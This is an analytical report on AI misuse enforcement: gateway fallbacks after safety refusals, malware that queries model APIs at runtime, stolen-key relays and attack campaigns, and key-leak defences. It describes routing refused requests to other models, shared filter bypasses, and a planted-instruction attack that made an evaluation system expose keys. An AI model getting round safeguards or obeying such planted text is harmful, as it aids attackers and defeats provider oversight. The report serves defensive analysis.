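API customers can accept Anthropic's choice or name up to three models from a list of permitted replacements. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* permits Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The first version supported only the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

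After a refusal, the response also names both models and the category that caused the switch. For about an hour, Anthropic stores a fingerprint of the conversation and the name of the model that took over, but not the messages themselves. It usually sends later messages straight to that model, so the customer doesn't get a fresh attempt at the stronger model with every message, although Anthropic warns that this is not guaranteed to work.

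Anthropic charges for refusals in three of the categories to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and chose the categories in which it had measured few false positives. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens, so a refused request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent. Ten thousand such requests would cost $100, which might discourage a student but is unlikely to discourage a criminal group or a government. Still, OpenRouter's policy of not charging for failed attempts creates the opposite incentive.

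A customer can still take a refused request to another company, but the fallback gives them a reason to stay. Someone with a harmless question about toxicology may get an adequate answer from Opus and never look elsewhere. The limits also depend on which company handles the fallback. OpenRouter accepts the same fallback setting as Anthropic's software, but applies its own routing rules instead of using Anthropic's feature. A developer who moves a program from Anthropic to OpenRouter without changing the setting could find that it now also responds to outages and rate limits.

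### Lawful reasons to keep a fallback

Most reasons for having a second route, such as provider outages, are unrelated to avoiding safeguards. GitLab, which makes a software development platform, has published its procedure for an outage at one of its model providers. Changing the model behind a feature normally requires a code change and a full release, which take 30 to 60 minutes. The emergency procedure in GitLab's *AI Gateway* cuts this to about two to five minutes. An engineer changes a stored setting, records the change and restarts the service, then restores the original setting after the incident.

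GitLab's worked example moves its chat and code features from Google's cloud to Amazon's but keeps the same Claude model. This avoids the main risk of displacement, because the model would probably decline the same requests on either cloud. An engineer also decides when to switch, regardless of refusals. A company that mainly fears outages can get most of the benefit of switching providers, with little of the risk, by using the same model on a second cloud.

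Over-refusal is a more difficult reason for switching. Anthropic calls Fable's safeguards "intentionally broad" and says they catch a large fraction of biology queries with both helpful and harmful uses, including drug design. It does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a document can cause a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. A chemist who meets such blocks every day has a good reason to want another model, and one research platform built its product to send refused biology requests to another model. However, the gateway cannot distinguish that chemist from someone who asks the same questions with harmful intent.

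Anthropic's verification programme for defensive security work, which covers Opus models, is slower than a fallback because customers must explain their work and wait for a decision. A fallback takes no effort, which is presumably why many developers would prefer it.

Companies also fear losing access suddenly, which happened to Belo and to users of Anthropic's two newest models in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the June export control directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on a Friday and concluded that it had to disable the models for everyone, which left customers who relied on them no time to prepare.

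Anthropic's older models kept working, so a customer could have switched to Opus 4.8 without changing providers. But a firm choosing a backup in advance could not have known that the next order would exclude the older models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described a continuing risk of the government turning the company's models off again. That risk is a reason to choose a backup from a second company, preferably one whose models the same order would not cover.

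A gateway can itself become a single point of failure. OpenRouter acknowledges that a database outage of roughly 50 minutes took down its routing in August 2025, and it advises customers to plan their own retries. A company might therefore keep a direct connection to a provider as well as its gateway.

### The end of subscription access for OpenClaw

A customer can also lose a route because of price. OpenClaw is an open-source harness, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it working as an agent on tasks with many steps. Until April 2026, people with a monthly Claude subscription could run it within their plan's usage limits. Anthropic emailed subscribers that from April 4 they could no longer use those limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw", as TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reported.

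Anthropic's stated reason was that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* explained that a flat monthly price does not suit agents that run continuously. Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they bought extra usage or paid through the API, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription.

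The Next Web (2026) reported that the change left thousands of users facing costs up to 50 times what they had paid before, and that Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party harnesses. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. His new employer, OpenAI, stood to gain from unhappy Claude users, but the complaint about cost does not depend on that.

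This was commercial enforcement, because Anthropic would still run the same OpenClaw task, with the same prompts, for a customer who paid the API price. It would refuse to build ransomware even if the customer offered to pay more. A subscriber who moved OpenClaw to a cheaper model was therefore looking for a lower price and did not bypass a safeguard.

The reason for a block matters when counting how many customers a provider lost. If the count ignored the reason, the OpenClaw users could make safety enforcement look much less effective than it is, and could make fallback look more sinister. Gateway makers have good reason to let customers switch freely over price and capacity, but they need a separate rule for safety refusals.

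### What gateway makers could do after a refusal

Apart from any legal duties, a gateway maker can choose what its software does when a provider declines a request. The easiest option is to restrict fallback to certain error codes. According to OpenRouter, its competitor Portkey offers such rules. A customer could allow a switch only after a server fault or a rate limit.

However, codes are an unreliable basis for switching rules. In July 2026, OpenRouter's documentation assigned code 400 to both content-filter blocks and model refusals. By October it assigned both to 403, which it also uses when a key lacks permission. A rule based on the July codes could therefore have stopped working by October. Worse, a program that treats every 403 as a key problem and switches immediately would also switch after a safety refusal. OpenRouter's typed labels are more reliable because they distinguish between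 content-filter blocks, model refusals and key problems.

Nous Research's Hermes Agent already takes the stricter option of stopping on a refusal. It switches immediately when a key fails, but it treats a labelled refusal as final, shows it to the user and logs the provider's category. In a long task, one mistaken flag from the classifier can waste an hour of work, and a customer who is often wrongly flagged may choose a gateway that keeps going after a refusal.

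The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has another reason to want a visible stop when a model refuses. A refused test task usually scores zero, so the refusal looks like a lack of ability. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes an option in its testing software that reports the refusal as an error instead. When a fallback model answers, the software records which model it was, so that nobody credits the stronger model with the weaker one's work. Businesses have the same interest in knowing which model wrote their translations or approved their invoices.

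A gateway could also allow a switch after a refusal, but only to approved models, as Anthropic does. Anthropic can do this fairly easily because it knows how capable each of its own models is and what safeguards it has. A gateway that offers hundreds of models from competing developers would have to compare them all and repeat the work with each new release. Developers whose models were left off the list would complain, perhaps with reason. A more modest version would exclude only models with no filtering, which would at least reverse OpenRouter's current advice.

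Recording refusals for review would interrupt customers least. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events. LiteLLM would need to add the reason for each refusal to the log entries it already keeps. The category, time and provider's reference number would be enough for an initial review, and would avoid storing the sensitive prompts that customers with zero data retention want nobody to keep. If a company runs LiteLLM on its own servers, its own staff would have to review the log. They could catch an employee or a thief misusing the key, but their review wouldn't help if the company itself were responsible.

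A hosted gateway such as OpenRouter is better placed to detect this switching because it can see one customer's request fail at two providers and then succeed at a third. None of the three providers can see that pattern alone. The gateway could review customers who show it repeatedly, though a security consultant doing legitimate work would probably rank near the top of the list. A company that sells neutral routing would also have to investigate its own customers.

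The most ambitious option is to tell the next provider about the refusal. That provider could then examine the request more closely, or apply its stricter classifier, without having to accept the first provider's verdict. But a false positive would follow an innocent customer to the next provider, and the customer might not want that provider to know about the flag. Providers would also have to agree on a format, because services can reject requests that contain settings they don't support. This happened in February 2026, when LiteLLM forwarded extra settings from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to cloud services in an incident that lasted about three hours.

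Gateways can also lose safety information by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic began moving a safety classifier for Claude Code from the user's computer to its own servers. The change required gateways to handle certain parts of the exchange correctly, and some, including LiteLLM, did not. LiteLLM released a first fix on September 22, four days after the rollout began. The fix was ordinary software maintenance. Passing on such signals intact is the least controversial thing a gateway maker can do, but it requires new work whenever a provider changes its system.

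## Malware that depends on a model provider's key

Malware, which is software built to spy, steal or do damage, may not recover from losing an API key as easily as a business, which can create another within minutes. If the malware contains a single key, every copy loses access to the model once the provider revokes that key, and nobody at the infected computers will supply a replacement. This makes such malware the simplest test of what key revocation achieves.

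### Why malware calls a model while it runs

An attacker who uses a model to write malware usually does so in advance, and the finished program runs without it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found twelve samples from a collection of AI-related malware on its customers' machines. Seven were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was written with the help of a model. Revoking the author's key would not affect existing copies.

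Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware the group had seen that calls a model during an attack. This can help the malware avoid detection, because antivirus software often looks for known malicious code and a model can write different code each time. A model can also adapt the malware's instructions to the computer or phone it has reached.

*Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes a demonstration by HYAS Labs, whose keylogger got some of its functions from OpenAI's API while it ran. The paper identifies the method's limitation as its need for a remote API, which someone else runs.

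A key stored in the malware gives defenders evidence as well as a way to cut off the malware's access to the model. A researcher who obtains a copy of the malware can extract the key and report it to the provider, which can then look up the account, its payment records and the network addresses of the infected devices. The stored prompts also show, in plain language, what the author wanted. If the attacker stole the key, though, the account records belong to another victim.

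### Three programs that used Gemini

Google found the PROMPTFLUX malware in June 2025. It contained a Gemini key and a module called "Thinking Robot", which requested new code for evading antivirus software. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. In another, the developer had disabled its self-update function. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a device.

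The hourly rewrite had a weakness because Gemini was instructed to put the same key into every new version, which would leave one of the code's most recognisable parts unchanged. The author had also set the program to use the latest release of a Gemini model, so it would keep working if Google retired an old model but not if Google revoked the key.

Google disabled what it called "the assets associated with this activity" and used the case to train its classifiers and the model to refuse similar requests. The refusals could still work after a key is revoked, because they would also apply to requests sent with a new key.

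Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) added HONESTCUE, which Google had first seen in September 2025. This program requested code for its second stage, which downloads and starts further malware, and ran the code in memory without saving it to disk. Google suspected that one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

HONESTCUE's prompts looked like ordinary programming exercises. One was just a request for a program that prints a greeting. Google acknowledges that such a prompt is unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who doesn't know where it came from. A request block would therefore probably miss it, but revoking the key works regardless of the prompt. Google says in the same report that it generally disables malicious actors' accounts and projects, but it does not name any that it disabled over HONESTCUE.

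PROMPTSPY, an Android program, used Gemini to work the phone's menus. ESET, the security company that discovered it in February 2026, found that it tried to lock itself into the list of recent apps so that neither the user nor the system would close it. The steps differ between phones, so a fixed series of taps would often fail. PROMPTSPY instead sent Gemini a description of the screen, received a position to tap, tapped it and sent back the result, repeating this until Gemini confirmed that the app was locked.

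ESET called this a relatively minor part of the program, whose main purpose was to let criminals watch and control the phone remotely. The company had not seen PROMPTSPY on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. But ESET found a probable distribution site and a fake bank page aimed at people in Argentina, which suggest that someone intended to use the malware.

A later edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, attached more importance to the model. ESET had described the prompt as fixed, but Google found that the goal came from a separate part of the program and inferred that the developers had planned for other tasks. Google disabled the associated assets and found no apps in its app store that contained PROMPTSPY. It did not say how many keys or accounts the "assets" included, or whether the operators had tried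 to return.

### LAMEHUG and the host's off switch

The clearest case in a real operation is malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using against Ukraine when Google identified it in June 2025. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls it LAMEHUG. While posing as an image generator, it requested Windows commands from a language model other than Gemini, first to gather information about the computer and then to copy documents. It ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

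The commands came from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model developed by Alibaba and hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models. Hugging Face, rather than Alibaba or Google, could therefore cut off the malware by revoking the access tokens that serve as its API keys.

Researchers disagree about where LAMEHUG got its tokens. Google thinks it probably used stolen ones. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, cites an analysis by the security company Splunk that reported no credentials in the program, and suggests that free Hugging Face accounts would have been enough. Google also saw the malware change between samples, so the researchers may have examined different versions. The disagreement matters to defenders because they can extract and report a token only if it is in the file.

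The table compares the four programs. Its last column is inferred from their design, because the reports do not describe a test of what infected devices do after a key is revoked.

| Program | What it requested from the model | Evidence of use | Action that Google reported | What would stop without a working key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code | Experimental | Disabled associated assets | Rewriting, though the existing copy would remain |
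| HONESTCUE | Code to fetch and start other malware | Probably a proof of concept | No specific action | Delivery of the other malware |
| PROMPTSPY | Where to tap on the screen | Possible campaign in Argentina | Disabled associated assets | Locking itself into the recent apps list |
| LAMEHUG | Commands to collect information and documents | Used against Ukraine | None, as another company hosted the model | Further collection |

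### Searching files for embedded keys

Defenders can find such keys before an attack. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format, so the researchers could search for them without knowing what the malware looked like. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro report in *LABScon25 Replay* that the search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

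Most of the files containing API keys were harmless programs in which developers had left their keys (Paganini, 2025, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*). A key in a file is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a provider that finds one has better reason to revoke the key than to ban the account.

The team also looked for malicious files by searching for stored prompts and using a language model to judge their intent. According to Cyber Security News, it focused on files with several keys, since malware developers may include spares in case they lose one. The search uncovered MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. MalTerminal relied on an outdated OpenAI interface, so it may be the earliest known malware of this kind. The researchers found no evidence that it had been deployed and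 thought its developers might have been security testers.

In a later search of VirusTotal, Fishbein's team extracted 647 different keys and tested whether they still worked. About 62% of the keys were for Gemini, and many came from Android apps. Only three still worked, all of them Gemini keys that developers had apparently exposed by mistake, and the team reported them to Google.

Fishbein takes this as a strong sign that providers scan VirusTotal and automatically revoke the keys they find. If they do, a malware author could lose a key before anyone works out what the program does. But she notes that many of the files were old, so their owners may have replaced the keys, or the keys may have expired. The three working keys came from recent uploads, which fits either explanation. A better test would be to upload new keys in harmless files and measure how long each one lasts.

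Even a fast scan would not protect the first victims, because it can begin only after someone uploads a copy of the malware. Malware aimed at a single government office may go unnoticed for longer than malware sent to thousands of people.

### Keys that operators can replace

PROMPTSPY shows how malware developers can prepare for a provider to revoke their key. The program starts with built-in credentials, but its operators can send it a new Gemini key from their control server, the computer that gives orders to infected devices. They can also change the address of the server that relays the remote-control connection. Google concluded that the developers expected defenders to block parts of the system and designed it to keep working when they did.

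Because the phones get the key from a control server, revoking it disables the function only until the operators supply another. Suppose 1,000 infected phones contact the server once an hour. If Google revokes the key at noon and the operators upload a new one at three o'clock, all the phones have the function back by four. If the key were built into the app, the function would stay off until the operators installed a new version on each phone. A replacement key may not be hard to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen model credentials.

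Other malware doesn't carry a provider's key. PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware prototype built by researchers at New York University, runs an open-weight model on the infected computer. No provider can switch that model off, but the attack depends on the victim's hardware. QUIETVAULT, which Google has observed in real operations, searches for passwords and other secrets using AI tools the victim has already installed, so any account behind those tools belongs to the victim.

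Attackers can also use a model in the console that controls their malware. The Hacker News' *RatHat Android Malware Console Uses Gemini to Identify Higher-Value Victims* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the security company Cleafy has traced nearly 100 installations of one such console. If a console calls the model from the attackers' server, it doesn't need to send a key to any phone. Researchers who take the app apart would then find no key to report, and Google would have to detect the misuse from the console's requests.

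This may become more common. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly using autonomous systems made up of several AI agents. Attackers who run such a system on their own computers don't need to leave a key on the victim's.

### What revocation interrupts

Revoking a key has the greatest effect when the malware needs the model for an essential step. Without a model, HONESTCUE could not deliver its second stage, and LAMEHUG would have no commands to run. PROMPTSPY would lose much less. Its operators could still watch the screen, record the victim's PIN and control the phone, and its invisible overlays would still block attempts to uninstall it. ESET advises victims to restart the phone in safe mode and remove the app there. In every case, the attackers keep whatever they have already stolen.

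After a provider revokes a key, infected devices may keep sending failed requests until the malware's operators update them. The provider could still use the IP addresses behind those requests to estimate how many devices are infected and where they are. Delaying the revocation to gather more evidence would be hard to justify if the malware was stealing documents in the meantime.

A provider can also recognise malware by its prompt after the key changes. PROMPTSPY's basic instructions were fixed in its code, so Google could search for the same text in requests made with other keys and revoke those keys too. The operators would then have to change the program as well as the key. Searching for the prompt would work less well against HONESTCUE, because an innocent student might send much the same one.

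*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding markers in company documents for model providers to detect. A provider could then identify malware that sent those documents to its model, whichever key the malware used. This works only if the malware sends documents to the model. The LAMEHUG prompts that Google published contained only instructions, and the malware sent the stolen files straight to the attackers.

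If malware can receive new keys, revoking one disables it for longer when someone also shuts down the control server, because the operators then have no easy way to deliver a replacement. ESET traced PROMPTSPY's control server to an address hosted by Amazon, so Google could revoke the Gemini key but would have needed Amazon's help to shut down the server.

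## Attacks that run on other people's keys

If an attacker keeps a stolen API key on their own computer, researchers have no malware file to find it in, and the requests look to the provider like a paying customer's. In July 2024, someone used a Microsoft customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities with DALL-E, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft sells. Microsoft's incident team revoked the key. Microsoft later said that more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board and that it decided to pursue the people behind them.

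### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained every key, though it later said the customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform.

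The group sold access to the image model as a service. A user typed a description into a simple program, which sent it to one of the group's servers. The server passed the request to Microsoft with a stolen key and returned the picture, so the user didn't need an account or coding skills. This made the group a relay, an unauthorised reseller that sends customers' requests through accounts or keys the customers do not hold. The program also showed users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, and users shared ways around it.

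Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* distinguishes the creators who wrote the tools from the providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. According to an email to Microsoft's lawyers, more than 3,500 people were using one relay. The figure may be unreliable because several of the people who wrote to the lawyers seem to have been members trying to blame each other.

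Some users may have wanted only free access. Microsoft sued seven users under placeholder names and accused four of them of making harmful images. The other three had used the service unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a content filter would have had nothing to block.

Microsoft filed its lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and came to rely on laws covering computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. Because the case was civil, the company could ask for damages and court orders but not prison sentences. A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that it considered instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's lawyer Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*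 that the site would also help the company gather evidence about the people involved, learn how they made money and disrupt any further infrastructure it found.

The seizure, and the release of the court papers in January 2025, turned members against each other. They speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and sent those lawyers tips about other members. In February, Microsoft named four defendants who it alleges developed or supplied the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to police in several countries.

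Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, says the action cut off the group's revenue. The entry mentions no arrest or judgment, though other entries report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. Microsoft gives no figures for use of the service before and after the seizure, so the best evidence of disruption is that the group's members were alarmed.

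The lawsuit reached people whom key revocation had not affected. But Microsoft could revoke only its own keys, and it alleges that Yuen ran a version of the relay software for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as other apparent targets. A relay with keys for all five companies can lose access to one company's models and keep selling access to the rest.

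### Three hacking campaigns

Storm-2139's customers mostly wanted pictures, but Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes attackers who used stolen keys to run break-ins. Anthropic gives each group a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

GTG-50014 covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. During several break-ins, the affiliates also took AI keys, in some cases from the victim's software suppliers, so a company can lose a key without making any mistake itself.

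The attackers used one of these keys for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. One attacker also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards, with a web address that imitated the French police's.

Three weeks is a long time at the speed these groups work. In another of their break-ins, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud account in about three hours, so even a provider that noticed a stolen key within a day could be too late to protect the next victim.

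GTG-50029, a single French-speaking person, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The attacks ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The attacker wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and then rotated requests among those that worked. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of the records included people's political opinions.

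Rotating between keys makes each revocation less useful. If an attacker has twenty working keys and the provider cancels one, the attacker can keep using the other nineteen while looking for a replacement. To stop the campaign, the provider has to recognise that the same person is behind requests made with twenty unrelated customers' keys.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, began targeting AI companies to steal their API keys. The actor planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated evaluation system, causing it to expose the credentials it held, including the vendor's working keys for several model providers. The operation then switched automatically from the actor's own keys to the vendor's and continued attacking both the vendor and unrelated targets.

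Unlike a gateway's fallback, this switch didn't require a request to fail first. Once the attack ran on the vendor's keys, banning the actor's original account would no longer have stopped it. Anthropic could revoke the vendor's Claude keys, but not the vendor's keys from other providers.

A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. The actor repeated one working method with small changes for each target. The stated aim was to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but the actor tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Anthropic says that in each of these cases the keys came from customers' systems and that the attackers never broke into Anthropic's own.

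### Why stolen keys weaken enforcement

Anthropic sums up what a thief gains from a stolen key as "loot", "compute" and "cover". The key is loot because it can be resold. The thief may sell it through a broker, often to a relay, so the person the provider catches may have had no part in the theft. Revoking the key makes it worthless, but the thief can still steal and sell others. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that the security company Bitsight had found an autonomous hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that ran on stolen keys.

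An attacker with a stolen key gets compute at someone else's expense. This removes price as a restraint, one of the few that work without detecting anything. For instance, the key's owner would pay Anthropic's charge for some refused requests. The thief also never gives the provider a payment card, so investigators who follow the billing record reach the key's owner instead.

Using other people's keys hampers enforcement most by hiding the attacker, because the provider attributes the activity to the key's legitimate owner. GTG-50029 deliberately mixed its requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. If the owner is a security company that routinely asks about software weaknesses, a few hundred more such questions may not stand out. The provider also can't easily tell from the requests alone whether they come from a thief, a dishonest employee or a customer who has started a new project.

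Revoking a stolen key stops the owner's services as well as the thief's use of it. If a maker of garden tools uses one key for its translations and for a chat service on its dealers' website, revocation stops both. The disruption is worth it to end a break-in, but the choice is harder when the only evidence is one afternoon of unusual traffic.

Revoking a stolen key may not lock the thief out. Anthropic found that GTG-50014's affiliates created new credentials, including cloud API keys inside victims' accounts, to keep their access after a victim replaced the stolen ones. In such a case, revocation causes an outage for the owner while the attacker keeps using a key the owner doesn't know exists. The provider and the owner have to check every key on the account and, preferably, find out how the thief got in.

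### Harm to the key's owner

A stolen key can run up a ruinous bill for a small business before anyone investigates. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month. In February 2026, someone used their key for two days, mainly with Gemini 3 models for images and text, and ran up a bill of about $82,000, roughly 455 times what the team usually spent in a month.

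The developers said that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. It is unclear how the thief got the key, and the team disputes suggestions that it knowingly exposed the key. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* quotes a post in which one of the developers argued that such a jump "is obvious abuse" and that cloud providers should protect customers against it. The argument is persuasive for an increase of this size, but a provider that stopped every customer whose use doubled would interrupt many successful product launches.

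METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks. They consumed about $600,000 in credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR didn't have to pay for the credits because the model's developer had provided them for free.

The key was on a server that a researcher had set up to run AI agents. The server was behind a Google login, but a fault in the software, which an AI had mostly written, switched the login off without warning and left the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for such mistakes. Once inside, the attacker asked one of the agents for its key.

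METR explains why it took so long to notice. Its tests use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to seeing strange rate-limit errors. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit a limit. Nobody received a bill, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR says its own staff recognised that the increase did not come from an evaluation and then alerted the AI company.

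Besides losing the credits, METR had to revoke all of the researcher's access, replace every credential on the server, wipe the researcher's laptop and bring in security consultants. In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it and might be looking for access to advanced models, so it turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information to the attackers.

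### Searching public code for leaked keys

The easiest defence is to find an exposed key before a thief does. The owner can check code before publishing it. The website that hosts the code can also scan it, and the provider can revoke any keys the scan finds, as GitHub and Anthropic already do.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found about 28.65 million of them in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Leaks connected with AI services rose by 81%, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026).

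These totals are rough. GitGuardian originally counted 23.8 million leaks for 2024, but its newer comparison uses about 21 million for that year. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the totals depend on what the company's detectors cover and how it removes duplicates, and that finding a credential does not prove it worked or that anyone misused it.

GitGuardian repeatedly tested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). GitGuardian attributes this to owners' fear that changing a credential will interrupt a live service. Detecting a leak therefore achieves little by itself, because the owner may know about it and still leave the credential in place.

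That average covers credentials of every kind, and leaked AI keys may be less likely to keep working. Almost none of the AI keys that Fishbein's team found on VirusTotal still worked. The two samples differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap fits Fishbein's view that AI providers revoke leaked keys automatically. Automatic revocation will sometimes break a customer's program, but that seems acceptable when anyone on the internet can copy the key.

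Scanning might have helped against Storm-2139 and GTG-50029, which both collected keys from public places. It could not have found METR's key on the researcher's server or the keys that GTG-50020 extracted from a vendor's evaluation system.

### Credentials that expire or do less

An owner can also make a stolen credential less useful to a thief. A short-lived credential expires after a set time, perhaps an hour, and the owner's software automatically obtains a new one. A narrowly scoped credential works only for certain models or tasks. Owners have to choose these options, and can do so only if the provider offers them.

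In its complaint against Storm-2139, Microsoft quotes its advice that customers running live services should switch from API keys to Entra ID, its identity management system, or else monitor who has access to the keys and replace them regularly. But the complaint also describes keys as the default for most of Microsoft's cloud services, so customers who accept the default get the option Microsoft advises against. Changing the default would probably protect more people than repeating the advice, though it would make new services more annoying to set up.

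The METR theft provides some evidence that limiting what each key can access limits the harm if it is stolen. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models, and for models without their normal safeguards, separate from those for public models. The attacker entered the server of a researcher who had no access to the sensitive credentials. The attacker got $600,000 worth of access to public models but could not use the key to reach anything more dangerous.

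There is less direct evidence for short key lifetimes. The thief who used METR's key for three weeks had also set up lasting access to the server, so if the key had expired after an hour, they could have returned for each new one. Expiry would have cut off a thief who had only copied the key. Anthropic describes malware that gives attackers similar lasting access to victims' own devices, sending them each new login after the victim resets the old one. Expiry works best against copies of a key that circulate after the thief has lost access to its source, such as those sold through a broker. METR has since shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and reduced their permissions.

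### Spending limits and alerts

A spending limit works even if no one recognises the thief. If the Mexican team could have set a firm limit of $500 a month, a thief spending at an even rate would have reached it in about 18 minutes. The team would have lost access too, but it would have owed $500 instead of $82,000. The provider has to build the limit and enforce it quickly, since a limit checked once a day would have let through about $41,000.

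Spending limits protect large customers less well. A company that normally spends $50,000 a month might set its limit at $100,000 to allow for busy periods, which leaves a thief $50,000 to use. Limits cap the bill, but the bill is a poor measure of the harm. At Fable 5's launch price, even the Mexican team's hypothetical $500 would buy 50 million input tokens, and an attacker may need far fewer to break into a company.

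Alerts on unusual use can catch a thief who stays below the limit, if somebody reads them. METR's experience shows that people easily stop paying attention when harmless warnings are constant. METR has since worked to remove those warnings, added spending alerts to keys where it could, and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use. It has not reported that these changes caught a theft, so their benefit is expected but not yet demonstrated.

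The provider and the key's owner each have part of the information needed for an alert. The provider can see that the use of a key has changed, and it can compare customers, which helps when someone like GTG-50029 rotates among many keys. The owner knows whether a colleague has travelled or launched a product, which could explain the change. Google could have seen within an hour or so that a customer who usually spent $6 a day was spending about $1,700 an hour, but it would have had to ask the three developers whether the spending was theirs.

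## The Mexican government breach and other operations that used several providers

When an attacker uses models from two companies, each company has only part of the evidence. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the operation from outside the two companies and worked out what the attacker had used each model for.

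### The breach and its victims

Gambit published its first findings on February 24, 2026 and a technical report on April 10, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. In February, Claims Journal reported that the operation began in December, lasted about a month and took 150 gigabytes of data. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten government agencies and a financial institution among the victims. But by April, Gambit counted nine government organisations and dated the activity to mid-February and its preparation to as early as November 2025.

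The April version is more reliable because it draws on a detailed forensic timeline and lists what each organisation lost. The table is based on *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the security company SOCRadar's summary of the technical report.

| Organisation | What the attacker took or reached |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, 305 servers |
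| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
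| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 records of suppliers' bids |
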